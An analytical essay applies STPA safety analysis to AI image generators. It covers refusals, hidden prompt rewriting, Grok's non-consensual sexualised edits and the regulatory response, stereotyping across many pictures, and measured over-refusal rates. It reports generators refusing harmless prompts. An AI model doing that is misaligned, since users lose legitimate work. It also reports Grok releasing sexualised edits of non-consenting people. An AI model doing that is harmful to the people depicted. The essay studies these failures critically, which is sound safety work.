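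Three control actions in the example product cover the exchange between the product and its users. The product tells the user what it refused or changed (CA4), the user submits, revises or abandons a prompt (CA5), and the user publishes the image (CA6). The existing hazards are a mismatched image (H1), no image (H2) and an unsafe image (H3). None of these covers an ordinary-looking image that does damage once it is public, so the table adds H4, in which other people can see an image that deceives them or humiliates someone it shows.

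| Action and type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | One loss scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA4, not provided | The product does not tell the user that it changed the prompt when the user needs an exact picture | H1 | The interface shows only the picture, and the rewritten text stays in a log |
| CA4, provided | The product tells the user that the prompt broke the rules when the output filter had only timed out | H2 | The designers wrote one message for every kind of refusal |
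| CA4, too late | The product discloses a changed prompt after the user has published the picture as an accurate one | H4 | The notice is on a details page that few people open |
| CA4, stopped too soon | The product stops showing the reason for a refusal while the user is still rewording the prompt | H2 | The reason appears in a pop-up that closes after three seconds |
| CA5, not provided | The user does not submit a medical prompt that the product would accept | H2 | An earlier refusal convinced the user that the whole subject is off limits |
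| CA5, provided | The user asks for a sexualised version of a real person's photograph when that person has not agreed | H3, H4 | The user means harm, or assumes that the product would not offer a forbidden edit |
| CA5, out of order | The user mentions an essential detail after the product has settled the composition | H1 | The user expects later prompts to count as much as the first |
| CA5, stopped too soon | The user stops revising when another attempt would produce a usable picture | H1 | A run of bad luck looks the same as a limit of the generator |
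| CA6, not provided | None | – | – |
| CA6, provided | The user publishes a realistic picture of an invented event when viewers will take it for a photograph | H4 | The file carries a record of its origin, but the website does not display it |
| CA6, too early | The user publishes a picture of a colleague before the colleague has agreed | H4 | The product puts a share button under every picture and gives no reminder |
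| CA6, applied too long | The user keeps a picture online after the person in it has asked for its removal | H4 | The request sits in the website's complaints queue and never reaches the user |

One row is empty because keeping a picture private leads to none of the four hazards. That row would need an entry if, for example, a clinic had listed uninformed patients as a loss.

A user's malice affects only the last column of the table. Someone who requests a sexualised picture of a colleague takes the same unsafe control action whether they act out of spite or assume the edit is allowed. A clear warning might stop the user who assumes it's allowed but probably not the spiteful one, so the product needs a constraint that doesn't depend on the user's cooperation.

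Whether CA6 (publication) belongs in the analysis depends on who is doing the analysis. In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues draw the system boundary around the parts that designers, developers or automated agents can control to some degree. For example, a roofing company can put fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the house next door. By this criterion, a company that only sells an image generator can leave publication out, but one that also owns the social network where the pictures appear should include it because it controls both.

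### Whose action is a blocked prompt?

Rismani and colleagues (2023) published nine UCAs for the use stage, in which a filmmaker makes a video for a client. They assign two of these to the finished video, which they call an automated controller because it sends viewers a "call to action". But a video receives no feedback and cannot change what it does, so it can't carry out a safety constraint. If the filmmaker is the controller instead, they can follow the constraint by cutting a misleading scene or adding a caption explaining that a computer made it.

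Four of the nine UCAs belong to the filmmaker. In one, the filmmaker stops entering prompts because the first few did not produce the desired images. That context gives the reason for stopping, but not what made stopping a mistake. If the generator can't draw the scene, giving up early is sensible. The context should be "when another prompt would have produced a usable picture".

The filmmaker can't tell these situations apart. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others. Three failures in a row then happen 51% of the time (0.8³), so a filmmaker who always quits after three attempts would abandon about half of the scenes that the product can draw. Ten failures in a row happen only 11% of the time. A warning that "this kind of scene often takes several tries" would give the filmmaker a reason to continue. The study's workshop protocol included a question about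 whether a failure had made artists consider not using these models, but the paper doesn't tally the answers.

The study also lists the blocked prompt among the filmmaker's UCAs, as something the filmmaker fails to do. An analyst gets the safety constraint by inverting the UCA, so the constraint also falls on the filmmaker.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
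| Filmmaker, as printed | The filmmaker does not provide prompts because the product blocks them | The filmmaker must provide prompts that the product does not block |
| Serving code | The serving code does not start generation when the filmmaker's prompt is harmless | The serving code must start generation when a prompt is harmless |
| Product | The product does not explain a refusal when a reworded prompt would be acceptable | The product must explain what to change when a reworded prompt would be acceptable |
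| Filmmaker, rewritten | The filmmaker does not submit a reworded prompt when the product would accept one | The filmmaker must be able to find a wording that the product accepts |

A company could satisfy the first constraint by publishing a guide to prompt writing, without changing the filter. To test the second, it could collect 500 harmless prompts from finished storyboards, count how many the product refuses, and set a limit on that number. The printed row also doesn't distinguish a wrongful refusal from a correct one. If the filmmaker had asked for something prohibited, the serving code's refusal would have been correct and would not be a UCA.

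The study's links between UCAs and hazards also need checking. The table links all four of the filmmaker's UCAs, including the blocked prompt, to H3, which at this stage means that the video spreads false and harmful information. A blocked prompt produces no picture, so it can hardly spread false information. The likely cause is the table's leftover fourth hazard column, which seems to have shifted the meaning of the third. The paper's text also mentions a UCA about generators that work well for artists from specific socioeconomic conditions, but it is missing from the nine printed rows.

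### A refusal without a reason

Suppose the filmmaker is now working on a road-safety film and types "a girl lies in the road beside her bicycle while a driver runs towards her". The loss scenario then goes as follows:

1. The prompt filter scores the text 0.7 for violence, above the threshold of 0.6.
2. The serving code refuses to start generation, and the product replies "Sorry, I can't help with that".
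3. The filmmaker thinks of several explanations: the child, the injury, the car, the word "lies", or a temporary fault.
4. The filmmaker replaces the girl with a woman, and the product draws the scene.
5. The filmmaker concludes that the product never draws children in traffic, and leaves them out of the remaining scenes of a film about children's safety.

The filter may have blocked only a child lying in the road, in which case a girl standing beside a bent bicycle would have passed. The filmmaker reasoned sensibly but had too little information.

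Giving users a reason would also save them attempts. If five changes seem equally likely to help and only one does, a user trying them in random order needs three attempts on average, but only one with a useful explanation.

A product can explain the rule behind a refusal without disclosing the score or the offending word, for instance "I can't show an injured child, but I can show the damaged bicycle and the driver". Naming the word would show attackers which word to replace, but this explanation reveals little that a published policy wouldn't. For requests such as sexual images of children, the product should offer no help with rewording.

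### A rewritten prompt that nobody sees

Silent rewriting is harder for a user to notice than a refusal, because the user still receives a picture and sees no sign of a problem. Suppose an author needs a plain illustration for a bird guide and types "a robin on a branch". The rewriter adds snow and evening light to the prompt. The author sees snow in the picture and tries "a robin on a branch, no snow". The rewriter turns this into a long description of a winter garden without snow, and the generator draws snow anyway, because image generators often draw things that a prompt says to leave out.

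The user now believes that the generator can't draw a robin without snow, though the original five-word prompt might have produced the right picture. The user may write increasingly long prompts, which give the rewriter more to change, or switch to another product, but neither response addresses the cause.

In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, hidden rewriting cancelled more than half of the benefit of a better generator. This result fits the scenario but doesn't prove it. No participant knew about the rewriting, so the experiment could not measure how much of the loss came from hiding it. Adding a group that could read every rewritten prompt would make that measurement possible. If this group did as badly as the participants whose prompts were secretly rewritten, disclosure alone would be a weak remedy, and a product would do better to let users turn rewriting off.

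Disclosure also has a drawback, because few people want to read a paragraph of lighting instructions every time they ask for a birthday card. A short line such as "I added a winter setting" would show the user what to correct, and the full text could sit behind a link. The line has to appear next to the picture, because users may see a notice on a separate page too late.

### A picture that passes every check

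In the third scenario, the models and the serving code work as designed. A user uploads a photograph of a local councillor and asks for "this man asleep at a desk in a meeting room". The prompt filter finds nothing sexual, violent or hateful. The generator makes a convincing picture, the output filter scores it 0.02, and the serving code releases it. The user then posts the picture with the caption "Our councillor during last night's flood debate", and several thousand people believe it.

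The same picture could have been a birthday joke that the councillor requested. Whether it causes harm depends on the caption and the audience, and neither exists when the output filter runs. A better image classifier wouldn't fix this, because the missing information isn't in the image. The product could refuse to edit recognisable people without their agreement, which would also block the joke, or it could attach a label and rely on other websites to show it.

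Labels help much more against deception than against humiliation. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that from 2 December 2026, the EU requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content even from generative systems already on the market before August. A visible label based on such a mark could have shown the councillor's voters that the picture was fake. It would do little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her, since they may already know it is fake.

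### Grok's pictures of real people on X

This happened on a very large scale around the start of 2026. Elon Musk's social network X had built the image editor of the chatbot Grok into its service. Grok's developer, then called xAI, now belongs to Musk's company SpaceX. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a user could take a picture from somebody's post, have Grok edit it, and share the result on X.

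Many users asked Grok to undress people. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* cites a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January. The study found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. These figures don't measure how many of the people were real or had agreed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

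X first responded by warning its users. At the start of January, its Safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning puts the whole constraint on the user, as does the UCA about the blocked prompt, and any punishment comes after the image exists.

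X then restricted some image features to paying users. Popular AI points out that this changed who could send requests but not how Grok handled them. Virginia alleges that people could still produce abusive images after the change.

The third response constrained the product itself. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop people from using the Grok account to create intimate images. Ofcom (2026) called this a welcome development but kept the investigation open.

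Accounts of these measures differ. *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix* describes a block on editing images of real people and a location-based block on generating images of people in bikinis or underwear. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. A block that depends on the user's location leaves a gap, because the person in the photograph may live somewhere else.

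The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users explicitly said that the subjects had not consented. The product had received the information about consent, so the fourth step of an STPA can rule out a missing sensor as the cause of those images. Either Grok misinterpreted the statement or its rules gave the statement too little weight.

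The case illustrates all four types of UCA. The entries below are an analyst's reading of these events, not findings by a regulator or a court.

| Type | Unsafe control action | What suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | X does not let people refuse edits when it puts the editor into the network | State attorneys general later asked X for such a control |
| Provided | Grok releases a sexualised edit when the person in the photograph has not agreed | The reports of real people undressed, and the later Reuters test |
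| Too late | X restricts the editor after users have already made large numbers of sexualised images | AI Forensics' sample begins on 25 December, about three weeks before the measures that Ofcom welcomed |
| Applied too long | X keeps displaying an abusive image after learning of it | The attorneys general asked for the removal of existing images, though this does not show how long any of them stayed up |

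These UCAs also have causes inside the company. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. In STPA terms, X drew its system boundary around the social network but left out a generator built into it. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of monthly users.

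An STPA might not have prevented any of this. Vergnolle argues that the company removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. If so, the company may have understood the hazard and accepted it. The stakeholders who take part in an STPA choose which losses it covers, so a company can leave out harm to people it has decided to ignore.

### Where the Grok cases stand

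As of early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided its case. Ofcom reported in October that its investigation had reached the deciding phase, according to The News International. After X changed its age checks, Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Before it can find a breach, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's data protection regulator has also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

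California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and related companies on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the two states argue the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards. The states also allege that the companies misled people about the safeguards they had. X's safety team replied that X and Grok prohibit such images and that users had deliberately got around the protections. Both cases are unresolved.

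In July, xAI also sued a user, a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had made child sexual abuse material with Grok. At the same time, plaintiffs in other suits against xAI were making the opposite argument about responsibility, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. An analyst doesn't have to divide the blame, as a court may, because the user's request and the product's release of the image are separate control actions, and each needs a constraint.

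The EU has made part of that constraint law. Since 2 December, its AI Act has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers systems not built for this purpose. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

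### Adding the people in the picture

The people Grok undressed in images had not asked it for anything, and some may never have used X. An analysis that includes only users, models and teams leaves them out. The seven control actions of the example product also omit such people, as does the 2023 study. Rismani and colleagues asked artists in workshops who a finished piece of art might harm, but their use-stage analysis includes only a client, a filmmaker and the viewers. Their list of losses includes reputation, but they derived that loss from artists' and developers' desire to protect their own reputation and their company's.

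X's risk reports left out the same people. According to Vergnolle, the reports treat protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting their access to the platform. These measures don't protect a child whose school photograph is uploaded by someone else.

To include depicted people, the analyst adds a new loss in the first step, in which a person shown in an image loses privacy, dignity or reputation. Hazard H4 leads to this loss. In the second step, the analyst adds the depicted person to the control structure, with two control actions and the feedback that each one needs.

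| Control action | What it acts on | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CA8: the depicted person permits or forbids edits | The serving code's decision to start generation | Notice that somebody wants to edit a picture of them |
| CA9: the depicted person demands removal | The published image and its copies | Notice that the image exists, and confirmation that it is gone |

In January, the attorneys general of 35 US states and other jurisdictions asked for something close to CA8. Their letter called on the company to let X users control whether Grok can edit their content, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. X could do this fairly easily for a picture that a user selects from a post, because the software can identify the account that posted it.

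However, the person who posts a picture is often not the person in it. Suppose a woman without an X account appears in a friend's holiday photograph, and the friend has never changed the default setting. A stranger asks Grok to undress her. Only the friend can change that setting, so the woman cannot forbid the edit, and she is not notified of the request. She learns of the image from a colleague two days later, after other people have copied it.

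A company could try to give her CA8 by recognising her face and asking her first. But it would then need a database of the faces of people who never signed up, which would itself be a serious privacy problem. Asking the user to tick a box that says "this person has agreed" avoids the database, but then the only evidence of consent comes from the user, who has a reason to lie.

The serving code should refuse by default to make sexualised edits of anyone who appears to be real, without needing a message from the person depicted. This will sometimes refuse an adult who wants such an edit of their own photograph, and it will fail when a filter mistakes a real person for an invented one. The default is consistent with the EU's new rule, which requires the depicted person's explicit consent. A product that can't reliably obtain that consent should treat it as absent.

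CA9, the depicted person's demand for removal, still matters for images that get through, and it needs to be checked separately against the four types of unsafe control action. The person can't demand removal if the complaint form requires an account. The demand comes too late if nobody tells them about the image. It can also have no effect if the company deletes one post and leaves the copies. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. A company could test its complaint channel by having someone without an account report a harmless test image and timing how long every copy takes to disappear.

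## Does STPA find social harms it was not designed to name?

The example analysis did not cover the people in pictures until an analyst added a loss for them. In *Beyond the ML Model*, however, Rismani and colleagues reported that unmodified STPA and FMEA uncovered social and ethical risks in an image generator, although engineers had designed neither method for that purpose. These included some risks the team had not seen in the literature. If this held generally, a company could expect an ordinary safety analysis to find stereotyping and exclusion as well as timeouts and bad thresholds.

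The study supports the claim that STPA helps trace a social harm to the actions that could cause it, once somebody has named the harm. It doesn't show that STPA finds social harms it was not designed to name.

### The filter that removed new words

The team's main example is the language filter that also removes new English words. It is hard to tell how much STPA contributed to this finding. The paper prints it as an FMEA failure mode, which the lead author found by considering what else the step "filter for non-English data" might do. The paper reports that STPA produced the same insight but doesn't print the UCA. The only printed UCA about this filter concerns a training set that becomes too small, and the UCA is not linked to a lack of diversity. The printed part of the STPA therefore records no social harm from this filter.

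Both methods can lead an analyst to find that the filter removes some English words, but neither supplies the fact that makes this a social harm, which is that new words often come from marginalised groups. An engineer who didn't know this might record the effect as "slightly smaller vocabulary" and give it a low severity score.

The team had plenty of such knowledge. In the second workshop session, before the artists discussed harms, a researcher presented a taxonomy of the social harms of algorithms, which five of the study's six authors had helped to write. The protocol then divided the artists into five groups, one for each heading of the taxonomy. The team also drew on a review of harms described in the literature. The list of losses included "loss of diversity", and one of the three data-processing hazards was a training set that is not diverse. The team needed only a small inference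 to get from that hazard to a language filter that excludes some people's English.

The team did ask the artists, as part of its protocol, which harms the taxonomy lacked. It also asked for their three most important values in the first session, before the taxonomy came up, and the developers named diversity in their own interviews. Asking stakeholders what they value is part of STPA, so the method deserves some credit for the list of losses. But STPA doesn't specify whom to ask or which social harms to raise. A team that interviewed only its own engineers could follow the same four steps and identify only losses of uptime and revenue.

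### Finding a harm and tracing one

An analyst discovers a harm when using the method leads them to add it to their list of harms. They trace a harm already on the list when they use the method to find the actions and causes that could bring it about.

By definition, every unsafe control action in STPA must lead to a listed hazard, and every hazard to a listed loss. The third step can therefore reveal a new route to a known loss, but not a new kind of loss. The language filter is a new route to a loss of diversity. Filtering requirements that reach the product team too late to be used are another, and they are better evidence for STPA because FMEA missed them.

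Vague losses complicate this a little. If the team had listed only efficiency, quality and reputation, an analyst might still have recorded the language filter because a newspaper story about it could damage the company's reputation. But the company would then treat the filter as a publicity risk to itself rather than a harm to artists, and might rank it low because the affected artists are few and seldom complain.

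An analyst who draws the control structure and notices a person with no control actions may also return to the first step and add a loss. STPA encourages such revisions, so it can lead an analyst to discover a missed loss, but none of its steps requires that discovery.

In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues moved towards this view. They write that applying the first step to AI "required a substantive reinterpretation", and they advise analysts to take losses from existing harm taxonomies, regulations and research with affected communities. The guideline lists the five headings from the workshops' taxonomy: representational harms (such as stereotyping), allocative harms (such as losing a job opportunity), quality-of-service harms, interpersonal harms and harms to society. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that the unchanged method was enough, because analysts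 who need a list of social harms at the start are finding those harms through the list rather than through STPA.

Rismani and colleagues accept that no method, including PHASE, can force an analyst to be exhaustive. But they argue that listing losses first makes an omission "visible and open to challenge" instead of leaving it implicit.

Their own running example supports their argument. It covers COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and lists four losses: the reputation of Northpointe (the company behind the program), justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. The company and the judge each have their own loss, but a defendant who stays in jail because of a wrong prediction appears only implicitly, under "justice". A reader can see this imbalance in seconds, but it would have been much harder to see if the analysis had begun with the program's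 error rates.

However, only people who see the list of losses can challenge an omission, and if the list stays in a company's internal files, only employees can do so. It also matters when people join the analysis. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a project whose researchers considered a full STPA too complex for their participants. They asked participants to concentrate on mapping the control structure, then used the results in a full STPA. People who join for that step can point out a missing regulator or community group, but unless they also see the losses, they can't object that the analysis is meant to protect the wrong things. Seeing the losses matters even more if analysts follow PHASE's advice to list no more than ten, because a short list encourages broad entries like "justice" that obscure who is losing what.

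In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted an older safety technique to look for unfairness. They give analysts eight known root causes as prompts, including unrepresentative training data, developers' subjective assumptions and requirements that leave people out. They warn that analysts also need detailed knowledge of the process from the people who work in it. When they applied the method to hiring at a machinery company and a university, they found fairness hazards in up to 27% of the process elements, and staff confirmed that these were relevant. STPA probably needs similar prompts and staff knowledge to find social harms, since even a method designed to find unfairness needs them.

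### Prescription scores and police face recognition

The other main test of the idea is *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, which applies STPA to two systems whose mistakes are more serious than a bad picture. One is a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing certain drugs, which doctors and pharmacists in most US states see when they prescribe or dispense those drugs. The other is face recognition that police use to identify suspects. The researchers couldn't examine the scoring system or the police version of the face recognition system, so they worked mostly from manuals, patents, testimony and published research.

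Their most interesting finding is that the drug score can work against its stated goal of reducing addiction and preventing overdoses. Its developers optimised it to reduce drug diversion, which means illegal distribution or use that the prescriber didn't intend. A doctor whose patients have high scores may look careless, so the doctor turns such patients away. A patient in pain then buys drugs on the street, where the risk of an overdose is higher. Diversion of prescriptions falls and deaths may rise, even though the software works as designed and each person has an understandable reason for what they do. STPA is well suited to tracing how this kind of harm arises.

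Jatho and colleagues write that STPA revealed this mismatch immediately, while earlier researchers had needed substantial effort to identify it. The comparison isn't fair, because the earlier researchers had already published their finding. The error rates in the analysis also come from earlier work. Kilby found that only 11% of the patients in the top 1% of scores were true positives, and the STPA showed where this number mattered.

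The list of losses included social harms from the start, since the first draft had more than thirty possible losses and one was inequity between social groups. The final version has five categories, one of which covers allocative, representational and quality-of-service disparities, which are three of the taxonomy's five headings. The researchers say they paid special attention to social and ethical outcomes. They credit a sociologist on the first team with helping both analyses, and they warn that an STPA depends on the experts involved much more than a conventional safety analysis does.

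The face recognition analysis produced 21 hazards and 32 UCAs. Some of the UCAs depend on already knowing the harms that the analysis is meant to find. In one, the development team does not provide success metrics that cover social and ethical impacts. A team that had never thought about such impacts wouldn't know how to act on it. "The team does not measure false matches separately for each ethnic group" would be more useful, but whoever writes it must already know that false matches may differ between groups.

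The paper by Jatho and colleagues is decent evidence that STPA can trace social harms, but very little evidence that it discovers them. They didn't run FMEA, a checklist or an ordinary brainstorming session on either system, so we can't tell what STPA added. They suggest that STPA could have revealed the need to check for racial disparities in a healthcare algorithm. This is plausible, but it is a guess made in hindsight, because other researchers had already found the algorithm to be biased.

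The face-recognition study makes a distinction that the image studies lack. It separates losses that individuals suffer from losses that exist only at the level of society, such as the loss of opportunity for a whole population. In its example, a system with 99.9% accuracy would still misidentify 5,400 people if police used it on New York City's 5.4 million adults. A claim of "at least 99% for everyone" can also hide differences between groups. If accuracy is 99.9% for one group and 99.0% for another, both meet the standard, but the second group has ten times the error rate, which nobody could see by examining a single search.

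### When no single picture is unsafe

Stereotyping in pictures is a harder form of the same problem. Suppose users ask an image product for "an engineer" a thousand times, and 950 of the pictures show men. Each picture is acceptable on its own, because many engineers are men and the prompt didn't specify a woman, so an output filter would have no reason to withhold it. But together the pictures present engineering as a job for men.

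A UCA concerns an action in a context. An analyst who considers the 950 pictures one at a time will judge none of the releases unsafe. More detail about the individual requests would not change any of these judgments, so a more careful analysis of the same kind wouldn't help.

This is the hardest objection to using STPA for social harms, but it doesn't rule STPA out. Safety engineers control totals as well as single events. A hospital radiographer wears a badge that records radiation over weeks or months, because small doses that are each acceptable can add up to a harmful one. STPA can handle a total in the same way if the loss, the hazard, the controller and the feedback all refer to that total.

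For the engineers, the analyst could add a loss in which a group loses standing or opportunities because pictures keep showing it in a narrow set of roles. The new hazard, H5, is that the product's pictures for an open prompt show one group more often than an agreed limit. The difficult part is deciding whose action leads to H5. Here are three attempts, with an invented limit of 80%:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Feedback it would need |
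|---|---|---|
| Generator | The generator draws a man when the prompt says "an engineer" | None |
| Rewriter | The rewriter does not specify a woman when the prompt leaves gender open and more than 80% of the last 1,000 engineer pictures showed men | A running count of who appears in different users' pictures |
| Product team | The product team keeps a rewriter and generator in service when more than 80% of test pictures for "an engineer" show men | A regular test with many pictures for each prompt |

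The first entry would forbid 950 acceptable pictures. The second is valid, since Thomas's formal version of STPA allows any variable in the context, including a count of past pictures, and it would lower the share of men. But the gender of the engineer in one user's picture would depend on which pictures other users had received earlier. The rewriter would also need an exception for prompts that already determine who should appear. The lack of that exception could explain the Gemini failure.

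The third entry is the most practical, because the product team chooses both models and can change them. It requires a tenth control action, CA10, in which the product team releases, changes or withdraws a combination of rewriter and generator. None of the nine existing actions covers this. CA7 comes closest, but it only sets filter thresholds, and no threshold would change the share of men.

CA10 needs feedback that the example product doesn't collect. One requirement is a large enough sample. If a share *p* of the pictures show men, a test with *n* pictures has a margin of error of about

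1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at 0.95, this comes to about 4 percentage points for 100 pictures and a little over 1 point for 1,000. An individual user sees far fewer pictures. Someone who gets four will see four men 81% of the time if the true share is 95%, and 41% of the time if it is 80%. A user who sees four men in a row therefore learns very little about whether the product is within the limit.

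Someone also has to label the pictures by gender. Software that guesses gender from appearance makes mistakes, and most of it has no category for people who are neither men nor women. The team also has to decide how many pictures of men is too many. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pictures of engineers show men. That is 100 too many if the target is the share of men among engineers in the users' country and that share is 85%, but 450 too many if the target is an even split. STPA requires the team to write down a limit, which is useful, but it does not help them choose one.

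OpenAI introduced a control of this kind in 2022. According to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". This context is well chosen for a UCA because it excludes prompts that do specify them. OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 2% to 24% and a rise from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold.

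Early users had flagged biased pictures during a preview, and OpenAI used their reports to design and evaluate the change. So complaints can reveal a strong skew, even if each user sees only a few pictures. They are much less useful for showing whether a later version has reduced the share from 95% to 80%.

An analyst who began with the control actions in a single request would probably never reach H5. Starting with a loss about stereotyping would give a better chance, because the analyst could see that no UCA for CA1 or CA3 leads to that loss. A loss with no UCA is a sign that the diagram lacks a controller. STPA's links between losses, hazards and actions have the advantage of exposing this gap, but only if somebody has listed the loss.

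### Do wrongful refusals fall equally on everyone?

The example analysis includes a UCA in which the serving code refuses a harmless prompt that mentions a lesbian couple. This is plausible, but there seems to be no published test of whether image products refuse prompts about one group more often than otherwise identical prompts about another. The nearest evidence, the uneven refusals of political scenes in the study by Urman and colleagues, concerns places rather than groups of people.

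*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best large measurement of wrongful refusals. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful, in nine categories. One example is a request to illustrate blowing up infrastructure in Minecraft. They kept the prompts that another model tended to refuse, so the refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. They tested four image generators, one of them through two interfaces, on 200 prompts per category (100 for the ChatGPT version). They also made a harmful counterpart for nearly every prompt.

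| System | Refusals of harmless prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts about discrimination | Refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 11.0% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 13.0% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 34.5% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 28.0% | 76.3% |

All of these systems are now old, but the differences between them are still informative. DALL-E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through the developer interface. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters in both places but set a stricter policy in ChatGPT. If so, the difference comes from decisions like CA7 rather than from the generator.

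Stricter filters were also not always better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. For illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts but only 67% of the harmful ones. One system refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a realistic version of the same scene.

The column on discrimination doesn't answer the question about minorities. Many of its prompts mention real groups, including one in which a Buddhist monk tries to walk through a brick wall and leaves a chalk outline. But Cheng and colleagues don't report refusals by group, and they have no matching prompts about people in general. FLUX1.1 Pro refused a third of these prompts, which may be because they named a group or because the scenes were odd or looked violent.

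A company could check for unequal refusal rates fairly easily with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "two women kissing at their wedding" and "a man and a woman kissing at their wedding". It would need many pairs, though. If the true refusal rates were 4% and 2%, 200 pairs would produce about eight refusals against four, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 pairs, it would be about 80 against 40, which is unlikely to be chance.

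The example control structure leads an analyst to over-blocking through the "not provided" entries for CA1 and CA3, but not to unequal over-blocking, because H2 (no image) is the same hazard whoever the picture is about.

This difference can be hard to see in an average. Suppose a product refuses 2% of all harmless prompts, but 10% of those that mention a gay couple, and such prompts make up 1% of the total. If the company fixed the problem, its overall refusal rate would fall only to about 1.9%, so a safety team that watched only that rate would hardly notice the problem or the repair. The analyst therefore needs a further hazard, H6, in which the product refuses harmless requests about one group more often than comparable requests about another.

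The entry about the lesbian couple is in the table because its author already knew, from outside STPA, that text filters can learn to associate identity words with abuse. The 2023 study shows a similar gap between what the team knew and what its UCAs recorded. Rismani and colleagues write in the text that a product might fail to make pictures for marginalised racial groups, but none of their eight printed UCAs for the integration of the models mentions any group.

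Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Rewriting replaced one of the example's hazards (no picture) with another (the wrong picture). If a product rewrote mostly prompts about certain groups, its refusal rates would look equal while the prompts about those groups produced worse pictures, so a test for H6 should also check what the pictures show.

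### Filters that changed who appears in pictures

A well-documented social harm in an image pipeline began before the product had any users. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, describes how OpenAI trained classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from its training data. OpenAI set the thresholds to catch nearly all of these pictures, and accepted that the filters would also remove many harmless ones.

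To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced fewer explicit images, as intended. But when the prompt was "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. If the data had started with 1,000 captions for each word, the filters would have left 860 for "woman" and 940 for "man", so the share for "woman" would have dropped from 50% to just under 48%. It's not obvious why such a small overall change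 would nearly eliminate female chief executives. The loss may have been greater among certain kinds of pictures, or training may have exaggerated it.

The repair was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight. OpenAI illustrated this with cats and dogs. If a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, only a third of what remains is dogs. Counting every dog picture twice during training restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture *x* came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each picture the weight

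P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*).

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection therefore counts four times. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. Because nobody has to list the affected groups in advance, the method can correct a skew the developers haven't noticed.

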